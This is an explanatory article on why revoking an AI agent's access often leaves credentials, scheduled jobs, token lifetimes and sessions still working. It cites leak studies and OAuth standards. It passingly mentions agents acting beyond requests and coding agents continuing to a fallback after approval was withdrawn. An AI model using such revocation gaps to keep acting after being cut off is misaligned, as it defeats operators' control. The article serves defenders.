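# What keeps running after an AI agent's access is revoked: credentials, scheduled jobs and standing payments

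## What has to stop when an agent's access is revoked

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act on someone's behalf through tools, accounts and payments. It can read a mailbox, start servers in a cloud account or place an order because a person or organization, its operator, has given it permission. Revocation is the decision that a permission should no longer apply. An operator may revoke access because a project has ended, a password has leaked, or the agent has begun to do things nobody asked for.

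Deciding to revoke an agent's access is quick, but carrying out the decision takes longer because the agent may have left a good deal behind in other people's systems. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists remote subtasks, entries in work queues, scheduled jobs, delegated credentials and reservations among the things that can continue after the program that created them has ended.

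A hypothetical small firm runs a purchasing agent. The agent holds an API key, a secret string that gives programs access to the firm's cloud account. It reads and sends mail from the firm's purchasing mailbox through OAuth, a standard that lets account owners give programs access without sharing their passwords. Some months ago, it scheduled a job to collect suppliers' prices every night at 02:00. It also bought a software subscription with the firm's card. At noon one day, the operator presses "revoke".

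### From a permission to an effect

A permission has no effect until several parties act on it. The operator grants the agent access. An issuer, the system that creates credentials and records their revocation, then gives the agent a credential, such as a key, token, session or certificate, that other systems accept as proof of permission. The agent presents the credential to a service, such as the mail provider, which checks it and carries out the request. Each action has a commit point, after which the system that started it can no longer take it back.

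*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes how a program would get access to a mailbox. The program asks the owner for permission, the issuer gives it an access token once the owner approves, and the program sends this token to the service with every request. The token stands in for the owner's login and consent, so the service only has to understand the token. This is convenient, but it also means that an ordinary request doesn't reflect the owner's later change of mind. That change has to reach the service by some other route, or the program keeps its access until the token expires.

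Jones and Hardt specify bearer tokens. Anyone who holds one can use it without proving who they are or how they got it. API keys commonly work the same way. A copy works as well as the original, so a service that checks only the credential cannot tell the agent from a stranger who found the key in an old file.

Agents lengthen the chain of authorization. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides it into five layers: the human user, the operator, an orchestrator agent that plans the work, the sub-agents that do parts of it, and the tools that carry out the final steps. Sub-agents may hold their own credentials, and each step may need a separate permission. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that access to a document need not include authority to send it to anyone. A single task can therefore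 depend on permissions from several issuers, and withdrawing one does not withdraw the others.

Researchers define the end of the chain slightly differently. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines the commit boundary as the last point where the system can withhold an effect. Zhu and Wang look for the point after which an effect can proceed without another decision about permission. The second point can come some time before the first. For example, a mail system might check the sender's permission only when a message enters the outgoing queue. The system could still hold the message back while it waits there, but nothing would prompt it to. Many of the actions that continue after revocation fall between these two points.

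### Five ways of ending access

"Cutting off" an agent can mean stopping its process, revoking its credential, suspending its account, letting its permission expire, or undoing what it did. An operator can do any one of these without doing the others.

Stopping a process ends one running program. If the purchasing agent has started a helper on a remote server with its own copy of the cloud key, the helper will keep working after the operator switches off the agent's machine.

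Revoking a credential does not stop the agent's process. Santos-Grueiro gave coding agents a task that ended with publishing code to a production system, then withdrew approval for that last step without telling them. When the publishing service refused the outdated request, the agents published to a separate test system in eleven of twelve cases. They had a valid approval for the test system, and their instructions named it as the fallback, so they broke no rule by continuing.

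The effect of suspending an account depends on the product. In Okta's identity-management software, deactivating an AI agent does not affect its credentials or linked applications. Deleting the agent removes it only from Okta, and it continues to exist at the provider where it runs. An agent marked "inactive" in Okta may therefore still be running with working credentials.

An access token expires automatically at a set time, but the permission behind it can remain. The sample token in Jones and Hardt's specification lasts 3,600 seconds and comes with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the program can exchange for new access tokens. Revoking the permission does not necessarily end the current token early. 1Password, which sells password and access-management software, warns users that when they revoke an application's access, requests for new tokens fail, but tokens already issued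 work until they expire, typically 60 minutes after issue.

Reversing an agent's action does not remove its ability to repeat it. If a firm calls a supplier to cancel a mistaken order, an agent that still has access can place the same order again. Revoking access also does not reverse what the agent has already done. Zhu and Wang designed a procedure to certify that a withdrawn permission can cause no further effects. Their certificate does not cover reversing effects that have already occurred or erasing information that someone has already seen.

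### The purchasing agent at 12:01

The "revoke" button in the example belongs to the platform on which the agent runs. It ends the agent's process, erases the platform's stored copy of the cloud key, and tells the mail provider to withdraw the agent's access to the mailbox. All three steps succeed. One minute later the following are still alive:

| What the agent left behind | State at 12:01 | When it can next act |
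|---|---|---|
| Cloud API key | Valid at the cloud provider; a copy sits in the script of the nightly job | At any time, for anyone with a copy |
| Mailbox access | No new tokens, but one issued at 11:45 still opens the mailbox | Until 12:45, if tokens last an hour |
| Nightly job | On the schedule | 02:00 |
| Software subscription | Active, with the firm's card on file at the vendor | The next billing date |

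The agent also emailed an order to a supplier at 11:58. The supplier has it and may already be packing the goods.

### Why actions outlast revocation

Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an agent's shutdown appears to succeed but some of its work can still finish. Before the shutdown, that work has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The controller asks for the task to end and receives a successful reply, which confirms only an attempt to cancel. The controller then revokes the agent's token and sees the local process exit. A remote worker can still pick up the queued message and turn the reservation into a finished transaction. Four different causes lead to outcomes like this, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

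**Unknown copies of a credential.** Anyone who has a copy of a bearer credential can use it. Copies end up in scripts, in the settings of other programs and in logs; Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses because servers are likely to record the addresses. Revoking the credential at the issuer disables all copies, including those nobody knew about, once the change has taken effect everywhere. Copies can keep working if the operator deletes only the visible one, as the button in the example did with the cloud key, or does not know that the credential exists. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes the Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025, in which attackers used OAuth tokens issued months earlier to get into more than 700 organizations. The tokens were genuine and nobody had revoked them.

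**Servers that have not received the change.** Large services keep many copies of their records so that a nearby server can answer each request. When someone changes the master record, the copies match it only after a delay. Engineers call this eventual consistency. For example, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps the master record of identities and permissions for its commercial regions in Northern Virginia. It sends every change to a read-only copy in each region, which is used to allow or deny requests made there. *Troubleshoot IAM*, a help page for AWS's identity system, attributes the delay to the time data takes to travel and to caching, the practice of storing a recent answer for reuse. A change may not be visible until the cached answer times out.

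AWS explains that anyone who reads the master record just after a change gets the new version, while the systems that authorize requests catch up later. An operator can therefore see in the console that a permission is gone while servers still accept requests that depend on it. The revocation window, which can be measured, is the time between the revocation and the last request that a service accepts with the old credential.

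A delay in revocation is a milder problem than a broken connection, because the delay ends by itself. AWS says that if the network between its regions fails, customers can keep using long-term access keys within a region indefinitely. That is sensible for businesses that want their systems to survive an outage, but presumably a key deletion ordered during the outage would not reach a region that was cut off.

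In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gateways, the checkpoints that pass an agent's requests on to its tools, and two receivers that each relayed revocations to four of them. They then blocked the path from one receiver to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways let through all 112 of the calls assigned to them, out of 225 in the test. Because the researchers chose how many calls went to those gateways, the result does not measure how often this happens in practice. It does show that an operator cannot infer from an accurate acknowledgement that the gateways are enforcing the revocation.

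An agent can use a permission to create something that no longer depends on that permission. Zhu and Wang give three examples of this: an agent may have used a token to obtain another token, to authenticate a lasting job, or to authorize a prepared operation that runs later without the token being checked again. The purchasing agent's nightly job is another example, as is its subscription, because the vendor starts each charge without the agent's involvement. The same can happen on a larger scale with a delegated agent, which, as Zhou and Zhang note, can continue after its parent has changed the plan.

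An approval can also stop being valid before the agent acts on it. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent prepares to deploy a piece of software and the owner then withdraws the only approval. The service confirms that the software and its destination are unchanged, and the deployment goes ahead. In the experiment with coding agents, a publishing step that checked only the state of the code applied all twelve production changes whose approval had been withdrawn, while a step that rechecked the approval at the moment of publication applied none. Deployed products have had similar faults. Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories from three agent products, all since fixed. Five concerned approvals that survived a change in the facts behind them, such as a rewritten script. The other twelve concerned approvals that had never covered what the agent did, so faster revocation would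 not have prevented those faults.

**Effects past their commit point.** The order sent at 11:58 no longer needs a credential. It is not a failure of revocation, because the agent had permission when it sent the order. If the order needs a remedy, the firm can ask the supplier to cancel it, but that is a new request to another business, which may or may not agree. The timing of each action matters because an order accepted at 12:05 with the withdrawn access would be a stale action, which some part of the system should have refused.

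Zhu and Wang argue against shutting down everything a revoked agent ever touched. They give the example of a remote worker that serves two owners, who each authorized it independently. If one owner withdraws permission, deleting the worker destroys the other's legitimate work, which is over-revocation. Leaving it untouched is no better, because it may continue the first owner's tasks under the old permission. In their scheme, the worker may continue only after it is explicitly switched to a permission that does not depend on the withdrawn one, and any tasks without such a permission must end.

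## API keys that never expire

An API key is a long random string that the issuer generates and links to an account or project. A program sends the key, or a signature made with it, with every request. The service looks up the key, checks its permissions, and carries out the request if the key is still active. Some issuers, such as AWS, split the key into an identifier and a secret.

The OAuth access token in the last section stops working after an hour, but an API key commonly works until someone deletes it. Many issuers let the owner set an end date, but owners have a reason to avoid one, because a program stops working if its key expires unexpectedly. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), by GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets, cites one organization that said it gives its keys two-year lifespans because its storage software can't warn it when a key is about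 to expire.

### From creation to deletion

Someone creates a key in the provider's console and pastes it into a settings file or password store. The program that needs the key reads it from there, often through an environment variable, which is a value the operating system passes to a program at startup. If the program runs on a laptop, a test server and a production server, each probably holds a copy of the key.

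Some build tools make more copies of a key when they prepare software for release, because they replace a reference to the key with the key itself. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for exposed keys. Of the exposures in JavaScript files, 62 percent were in bundles, the combined files that build tools produce. One site owner told them that a plugin had copied every environment variable into the site's public code, including private ones that the pages never used.

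A key can survive after the file containing it is deleted. Container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, are built in layers. GitGuardian recovered a token from an early layer of one image even though the builder had deleted the file in a later step. Git, which most programmers use to track changes to code, also keeps the old version of a file after someone removes a key from the current one.

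Staff also paste keys into tools such as Slack and Jira to get urgent repairs done. Of the leaks GitGuardian logged in 2025, 28 percent were entirely outside code, in tools like these, so a search of the code alone would have missed them.

When the owner deletes the key, every copy stops working after a delay. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured delays of about 8 to 23 minutes. The copies stay where they are and would presumably work again if someone restored the key, which Google's console allows.

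### Where an agent's keys end up

An agent may need a separate key for each outside tool. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a small program, the MCP server, passes requests from the model to a database or website. The user lists these servers in a settings file. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP settings files on the public part of GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Of these, 2,117 worked when the company checked. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides, which often recommend typing the key straight into the file.

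Some tool servers come with someone's API key in their code. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes one for Excel files that contained a plaintext key to Google's Gemini model, still active when the researchers found it.

Keys also reach the model. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 agent skills (add-on packages of instructions and scripts) drawn at random from a marketplace of 170,226. They scanned the skills for signs of leaks, ran the suspicious ones in an isolated environment with fake credentials, and confirmed problems in 520. The most common cause was developers printing values to check that a script worked, which does little harm in ordinary programming. But agent software feeds printed output to the model, so a printed key becomes part of the conversation, and a user can get it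 back by asking. The key may also end up in saved transcripts or the agent's own notes.

Many skills run directly on the user's computer, where they can read environment variables and cloud credential files. An agent may therefore have had access to keys that nobody deliberately gave it, and these would not appear in a record of the keys the operator handed over.

The files an agent works with can leak too. GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in January 2026. One was a token that gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation.

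In late 2025, malicious code packages collected secrets from the computers of software developers who installed them. GitGuardian analyzed the results from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The company thinks machines actually hold more, since the attack did not reach the folders where agents store their memory.

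An issuer can list the keys it has created but not the places where people have put them. Anthropic's *API Keys* documentation shows that customers can list their keys and see which person or service account created each one. Such a list covers only one issuer, and GitGuardian counts more than 1,270 providers whose services use keys, so the operator also has to know which ones the agent used.

### Why operators hesitate to delete a key

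When an employee first signs in to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Anthropic creates a key that belongs to that employee. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces* page, this key stops working if the organization removes the employee. Standard keys belong to the organization, and Anthropic leaves them unchanged when a user departs.

Standard API keys let a website keep running after the engineer who set it up resigns. They also make it awkward to cut off one agent, because the service can identify the project a request came from but not the program that sent it. If a firm's purchasing agent, website and backups all use one key, deleting the key stops all three.

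To avoid cutting off legitimate programs that share the key, the operator has to find every program that uses it, give each legitimate one a replacement, and only then delete the original. The agent's copy keeps working until the original is deleted, and any program the operator missed will fail when it is. GitGuardian says many teams do nothing because they don't want to break anything.

Demir and colleagues saw a pattern that fits this explanation. After they warned website owners about exposed keys, owners of the 50,000 most popular sites revoked them less often than owners of moderately popular sites. The researchers suggest that popular sites use the same key in more places, although they did not test this. Owners of the least popular sites also revoked keys less often, perhaps because they lacked staff.

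Hesitating to revoke a leaked key is not always careless, because revoking it can cause an immediate outage, while the owner can hope that nobody will misuse the key. That hope is less reasonable when the operator has decided to cut off an agent, because the operator already knows that an unwanted party has the key. Giving each agent its own key would remove most of the conflict between revoking access and avoiding an outage, but the separate keys have to be in place before the trouble starts.

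### How long exposed keys keep working

Nobody can easily survey the keys inside private companies, so the best evidence comes from keys that their owners exposed by mistake. GitGuardian has tracked secrets in public GitHub code for years. Of those it confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025 and just over 64 percent in January 2026. GitGuardian gives the share still working for later leaks as well:

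| Year of leak | Still valid at the latest check |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Almost a quarter of the 2025 keys had stopped working, while the share of 2022 keys that still worked fell by only about six percentage points in the latest year. Owners who disable their keys seem to do so early, and a key that still works after its first year will probably work for another.

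The evidence has gaps. GitGuardian's 2025 report bases its figures on more than 115,000 secrets that worked when the company first found them. The 2026 report does not give the size of the 2022 group or explain how the company retested it. Elsewhere in that report, GitGuardian tested credentials by submitting them to the services that accept them, and it presumably did the same here. That method leaves out secrets that GitGuardian has no way to test. The company estimates that about 10 percent of working secrets are low-risk, such as keys to test systems, and their owners have little reason to revoke them. GitGuardian also sells secret detection, so it benefits from alarming numbers.

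A study by Demir and colleagues at three universities provides an independent check. They searched for keys to 14 services in copies of web pages from September 2025, recorded as a browser would load them. Their software flagged about two million strings. They then tested the candidates with harmless requests, such as asking AWS which account a key belonged to, and 1,748 worked.

The researchers searched older copies of the same pages and found that these keys had been public for 12 months on average and 60 months at most. The average is rough because it leaves out keys that owners revoked before September 2025, which makes exposure look longer. It could also be too low, since the researchers searched back only five years and couldn't know how much longer the keys would stay up.

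They then emailed the owners and checked the keys every day for two weeks. The number of keys on the pages fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of working keys fell by only 26 percent, from 1,175 to 865. The starting totals differ, probably because three services blocked some of the tests. Many owners had taken the key off the page without revoking it. On day 172, 660 keys still worked, or 56 percent of the original 1,175.

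In response, owners revoked 55 percent of the AWS keys but only one Telegram key. Some had left their keys public on purpose. One explained that its AWS key could only add records to a single data stream. Others gave similar reasons, but their keys had much broader permissions than they thought.

Both studies measure how often owners delete leaked keys, so neither shows that deletion fails. Their results agree reasonably well, given that one covered keys leaked in code and the other covered keys leaked on websites. Neither study covered agents specifically, but an agent's key has no special feature that would make it expire sooner.

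### Deleting keys in bulk

An operator who can't tell which keys an agent used can delete every key it might have used. GitHub, which issues its own keys for reading and changing code, introduced controls for doing this across an entire enterprise in February 2026 (GitHub, 2026). In June it let administrators revoke all of one user's credentials, and on August 18 it announced in *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* that they could also choose a single type of credential. An administrator can now revoke every personal access token, GitHub's nearest equivalent to an API key, without revoking the SSH keys that employees use to log in from their own computers. The administrator can do this for everyone or for one user, and GitHub emails the people affected.

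The controls include two different actions. "Revoke authorizations" blocks credentials from organizations that require single sign-on, a login through the company's own identity system. The credentials still exist and still work elsewhere on GitHub. "Delete keys and tokens" ends them altogether, but only companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts can use it. Even then, some credentials remain:

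| Credential | Effect of "Delete keys and tokens" |
|---|---|
| Personal access tokens, user SSH keys, user tokens for apps | Deleted |
| Deploy keys, made for automated access to one repository | Deleted only if someone created them with a token that GitHub is deleting |
| Tokens that GitHub issues to an installed app | Not affected |
| The temporary token in a GitHub build job | Not affected |
| Keys from other companies stored in GitHub | Not affected |

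Agents often use GitHub's build system to reach a cloud provider. Deleting an agent's GitHub token does not disable a cloud key that the agent has already copied from a build job. GitHub tells administrators to replace the secrets stored on its site separately and to update credentials in outside systems.

Limiting a bulk deletion to one type of credential reduces the damage but does not single out an agent. If the agent uses an employee's account, deleting all of that employee's personal access tokens also stops the employee's other programs that rely on them. If the agent has its own account, the administrator can delete all of that account's credentials without affecting anyone else. GitHub warns that actions against all users will probably break automated processes, and that restoring them could take months. GitHub deletes credentials in batches, so it may also delete a replacement created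 too early.

Anyone who has the exact text of certain GitHub tokens can ask GitHub to revoke them, even without knowing who owns them. An operator who finds one copy in an agent's log can therefore disable every copy of the token.

### The purchasing agent's cloud key

In the last section's example, the "revoke" button erased the agent platform's copy of the cloud key but left the key valid. Suppose the operator notices this at 12:10 and finds the key in the cloud provider's console. As far as the operator knows, no other program uses the key, so they delete it without arranging a replacement.

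The operator has forgotten the nightly job, whose script contains a second copy of the key. By 02:00 the key's deletion has had almost fourteen hours to spread, far longer than the delays Leon measured at Google. The job starts on time because its schedule does not depend on the key, but the cloud provider refuses its requests. If the operator had instead erased only the copies they found, the job would have run as usual.

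The job will now fail every night, and the reason may not be obvious. Leon found that Google's usage graphs group requests made with any deleted key under one label, "UNKNOWN", so an operator could see that something was still sending requests but not which key it was using. A colleague who notices that the supplier prices are missing might open the script, see that the key no longer works, and paste in a new one.

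## OAuth refresh tokens, access tokens and cached sessions

The purchasing agent reaches the firm's mailbox through an OAuth grant, the mail provider's record that the mailbox's owner has allowed a program to do specific things. As the issuer, the provider can create new access tokens for the program as long as the grant lasts. Cutting off the agent therefore means ending the grant and dealing with the tokens the provider has already created from it.

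### From consent to renewal

When the operator first connects the mailbox, the process usually runs like this:

1. The agent's platform sends the operator's browser to the mail provider, along with the platform's identifier and a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The operator logs in on the provider's own page and approves the list.
3. The provider records the grant and sends the browser back to the platform with a one-time code.
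4. The platform sends the code to the provider, together with a secret of its own, and receives an access token and a refresh token.
5. The agent presents the access token with every request to read or send mail.
6. When the access token expires, the platform sends the refresh token to the provider and receives a new access token.

The operator has to be present only for the first three steps, and the last can repeat every hour for months. Microsoft describes the same silent renewal in Entra ID, its identity system. At each renewal, Entra checks its policies again and, if the user still qualifies, issues new access and refresh tokens. A revocation takes effect at the next renewal, which the issuer refuses.

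Microsoft ties a refresh token to a user and a program rather than to a single service, so the program can use one refresh token to get access tokens for anything it has permission to reach. An agent connected to both mail and files might hold a separate access token for each, with different expiry times.

### Changing the password or deleting the agent

The password matters only when the operator logs in to approve the grant. After that the platform presents tokens, so changing the password does not by itself end the platform's access. An issuer may choose to end existing grants when the password changes, but the revocation standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), does not require this and leaves many such choices to the issuer.

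Microsoft tells administrators to cut off a user by disabling the account, revoking the refresh tokens and disabling the user's devices, each with a separate command. An operator who only resets the password is relying on the issuer to end any remaining access.

Deleting the agent's account on its platform may not end its access to the mailbox either, because the mail provider keeps a separate record of the grant. Someone has to tell the provider to revoke it. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed their revocation request partly so that a program could do this when the user logs out or uninstalls it, leaving no forgotten grant. A platform that deletes only its own record of the agent never sends the request. The mailbox's owner can still withdraw the grant at the provider, if they remember that it exists.

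The provider will probably list the grant under the platform's name, not the agent's. If the firm also runs a customer-support agent on the same platform with the same mailbox, one grant may serve both agents, and withdrawing it would stop both, just as revoking a shared key would.

### Looking up a token or checking its signature

After the grant ends, the agent may still hold an access token. Whether the token still works depends on how the service checks it.

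A reference token is a string that means nothing by itself, so a service that receives one has to look it up with the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized this lookup. The service proves its identity to the issuer and sends the token. The issuer checks, among other things, whether the token has expired, whether it has been revoked and whether this service may accept it. The reply contains an "active" field, set to true or false. It can also list an active token's permissions and expiry time, but it should not explain why a token is inactive, so that outsiders learn little about the issuer's records.

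If a service looks up a token with its issuer on every request, a revocation takes effect as soon as the issuer's records change. But each lookup takes time and adds to the issuer's load, so Richer allows services to store replies and reuse them. A service that stores replies for five minutes may accept a revoked token for up to five minutes. Richer forbids services to reuse a reply after the token expires and suggests that highly sensitive systems store no replies at all. If the issuer is unreachable, the service must either refuse all requests or rely on old replies.

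A self-contained token carries the information that a service would otherwise look up, including the user, the permissions and the expiry time. The issuer signs the token digitally, so a service with the issuer's public key can confirm that the issuer created it and that nobody has altered it, without contacting the issuer. This check is fast and works even when the issuer is offline.

The signature confirms what the issuer decided when it signed the token. A later revocation changes the issuer's records but not the token, and the service does not read those records. *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) quotes an essay by Michał Piszczek that calls such a token "cryptographically valid and operationally unauthorized".

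| | Reference token | Self-contained token |
|---|---|---|
| How the service checks it | Asks the issuer | Checks the signature and expiry time |
| Messages to the issuer | One per request, or fewer with stored replies | None |
| When revocation takes effect | At the next lookup | At expiry |
| Longest delay | As long as the service stores a reply | The token's full lifetime |

The delays in the table leave out the time that the issuer's own servers need to exchange the news.

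A service can combine the two methods, since Richer's lookup also accepts signed tokens. For example, it could check only the signature when an agent reads a message and ask the issuer before the agent sends one. The agent could then keep reading for a while after revocation but could no longer send anything.

### What the revocation standard requires

To cancel a token under the standard, a program sends it to a special address at the issuer and identifies itself. The issuer checks that the token belongs to that program, then invalidates it. Lodderstedt and colleagues require issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens.

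| What the program does | What the issuer does under the standard |
|---|---|
| Revokes a refresh token | Must support this. Should also end the access tokens from the same grant, if it can revoke access tokens |
| Revokes an access token | Should support this. May also end the refresh token |
| Sends a token that is already invalid | Replies with code 200, the same as for success |
| Sends a request while the issuer is unavailable | Replies with code 503, and the program must assume that the token still exists |

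If the program revokes only the access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token valid, and anyone who has the refresh token can exchange it for another access token. Revoking the refresh token prevents this, but existing access tokens will keep working if the issuer cannot revoke them. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn organizations to allow for this when they assess their risks.

"OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation" (Lodderstedt et al.) calls for immediate invalidation but says that the revocation may reach some servers before others. Implementers should keep this delay as short as possible, but the standard sets no limit. Programs must not use a token after the issuer has confirmed its revocation. A well-behaved program will comply, but the rule does not stop someone with a stolen copy from using it on a server the revocation has not reached.

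Confirmation that a token has been revoked is weak evidence, because a platform that sends a mistyped token gets the same reply as one that sends the right token. This is reasonable for a program cleaning up after itself, since it could do nothing useful with an error and an invalid token is already useless. It works less well for an operator in an emergency, and Lane objects that the reply shows only that the issuer processed the request.

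Lodderstedt and colleagues say that OAuth token revocation is not, in general, a defense against theft. The request has to come from the program that received the token, so someone who finds a copy of a token in a log cannot normally use the standard to revoke it. GitHub has a separate service that lets them do this for GitHub's own tokens.

For self-contained tokens, the standard suggests two ways to limit the delay. The issuer can notify the service of a revocation directly, by a method the standard does not define, or it can issue short-lived tokens.

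### How long a self-contained token has left

Suppose that an access token lasts L minutes and that the agent always has one, because its platform renews the token at the moment of expiry. The operator revokes the grant at a time that has nothing to do with the renewal schedule. The age of the current token, a, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and L, and the token has L − a minutes left. The average over all possible ages is

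(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − a) da = L/2

An access token can remain valid for its full lifetime, L, after the revocation if the platform renewed it just before. A 60-minute token has 30 minutes left on average, and in a quarter of cases it has at least 45 minutes left, as with the purchasing agent's token at noon.

The real average can be higher because many programs renew tokens early to avoid a gap in access. If the platform renews a 60-minute token five minutes before expiry, the average remaining life rises to 32.5 minutes. An agent may also have several tokens that expire at different times, and it keeps some access until the last one expires. For n tokens with lifetime L and unrelated renewal times, the longest remaining life averages L × n/(n + 1). Five sub-agents with 60-minute tokens would therefore keep some access for 50 minutes on average.

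A thief who has the refresh token can keep access for longer than any of these averages by requesting a new access token every few minutes. In an emergency, the operator should therefore plan for access to last the full L after revocation. By contrast, an agent that requests a token only when it has work to do may not have a live one when the operator revokes the grant.

A token lifetime that seems short for a person can be long for an agent. In the essay that Lane discusses, Piszczek calculates that an agent could complete 90,000 actions during the life of a 15-minute token if the service accepts 100 actions a second. Few agents work that fast.

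In Microsoft Entra ID, an attacker's access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the user's account and revokes the refresh tokens, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* on Insinuator, the blog of the security company ERNW. Entra issues self-contained tokens and offers neither the standard lookup nor the standard revocation request. According to Insinuator, Microsoft considers a lookup on every request too expensive at its scale.

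Microsoft Entra gives each access token a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes, 75 on average, so that programs don't all renew at the same time. If every length in that range is equally likely and access is revoked at a random moment, the token has about 38 minutes left on average. That is slightly more than half of 75 because a random moment is more likely to fall within a longer token lifetime than a shorter one.

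Microsoft's guide for administrators and *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, both give the default lifetime of an access token as one hour. An administrator who relied on either could conclude that access had ended half an hour before it did. CISA's guide also says that nobody can revoke a Microsoft 365 access token. That is too strong now that Entra can notify some services of events such as a disabled account, although the tokens that make this possible may last up to 28 hours.

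Even deleting the account does not shorten the life of an ordinary access token. Microsoft says that Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may take up to an hour to react to a deleted account because it waits for the existing access token to expire.

Organizations can often choose L. According to Microsoft, longer-lived tokens need fewer renewals and improve performance, but they also prolong access after an administrator disables the account. The British Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* rejects its software teams' requests for anything but the default, because with an eight-hour token the ministry could not end a compromised session until the eight hours were over. By the calculation above, a session would have four hours left on average.

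### Credentials made from other credentials

An access token is the simplest derived credential, since the issuer creates it in exchange for a refresh token. Other tokens can then be derived from the access token. Suppose the purchasing agent sends its access token to a document service, which has to fetch an attachment from a separate storage service. The document service can exchange the agent's token for a new one that works at the storage service. The new token can have narrower permissions and a much shorter life. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines this procedure and gives an example in which the new token lasts a minute.

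The standard treats the exchange as a single event that does not closely link the old token to the new one, so extending the old token leaves the new one unchanged. Jones and colleagues say it may be desirable for a revocation to pass from one to the other, but they leave this to each implementation. They also allow the issuer to supply a refresh token with the new credential, for programs that need access after the original credential has stopped working. They expect this to be unusual, but an agent that works while its user is away fits the description.

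The delays can add up. Suppose a second issuer, at another company, accepts the agent's self-contained token and checks only its signature. The agent could exchange a revoked 60-minute token in its last minute for another that lasts an hour, which would give it almost two hours of access after the revocation. The second issuer can prevent this by making the new token expire no later than the old one.

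Token exchange can also make an agent harder to identify. Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which the new token can name both the user and the agent acting for them, from impersonation, in which the service cannot tell the agent from the user. An operator needs delegation to stop an agent without also cutting off its user.

In HashiCorp Vault, a widely used system for storing and issuing secrets, a token used to create another normally becomes its parent. Revoking the parent also revokes its children, their children and the temporary passwords that Vault issued to any of them. However, a program with enough permission can create an orphan token, which has no parent and keeps working after the program's own token is revoked. Tokens from an ordinary login are also orphans, so if an agent logs in twice, the operator has to revoke both tokens.

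An agent may have permission from more than one source, like the remote worker in Zhu and Wang's example, so revoking a parent permission shouldn't always end the permissions derived from it. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before its organization withdraws permission from the agent's manager. The export should go ahead only if the organization had also given the agent permission directly. Before the revocation, the two cases look the same because the agent can export data with or without that direct permission.

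A list of current permissions is therefore not enough to decide who should lose access. Choi and colleagues prove how much it can leave out. In a chain of ten agents, the organization authorizes the first and each agent authorizes the next. Anyone higher up the chain, including the organization, may also have authorized an agent further down directly. There are 45 possible extra grants, and none of them changes what any agent can do today. They can be present or absent in 2⁴⁵ combinations, about 35 trillion, and any two of these combinations require different decisions after some later series of revocations. Recording which grants exist takes only 45 yes-or-no entries, but someone has to keep that record from the start.

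The researchers also gave language models pairs of cases that needed opposite answers. Four models that saw only a short extract of the events got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted decision was added to the extract, they got both right in 15 or 16. The extracts were too short to include the full history, so the low scores mostly reflect missing information rather than poor reasoning. They are still a reason not to let an agent decide from its own notes whether it still has permission.

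Choi and colleagues compare two rules for revocation. A cascading rule also removes grants that depended on the revoked one and have no other support, much as Vault does with child tokens. A persistent rule removes only the grant explicitly revoked. Grants that depend on it stay on record without effect, and can become active again if their source regains its permission. An operator who restores a manager agent after an investigation could therefore unintentionally reactivate its helpers.

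According to Lane, a compromised session may have produced other means of access besides tokens, including new API keys, administrator accounts and presigned links, which are web addresses that let anyone who has them open a file until the link expires. The mail provider has no record of most of these, so withdrawing the mailbox grant will not end them.

### Browser and cloud sessions

Some agents work through a web browser, often relying on a login that a person has already completed. The browser stores a session token, usually in a cookie, and sends it with each page request so that the user doesn't have to log in again.

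According to Microsoft, a user who logs in to an application through Entra gets two session tokens, one from Entra and one from the application. The application then decides whether to let the user in. It may periodically send the browser back to Entra for another check, or never do so while its own session lasts. Entra cannot directly revoke the application's token. Disabling the account stops new logins, but an agent already logged in to the application can keep working.

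Suppose an agent starts a 12-hour session in an expense application at 09:00, and an administrator disables the agent's account at noon. The session will last until 21:00 unless the application is notified of the change. Entra can send account changes to connected applications, typically every 20 to 40 minutes, so access could end by about 12:40, but only if someone has set up the connection and configured the application to close disabled users' sessions.

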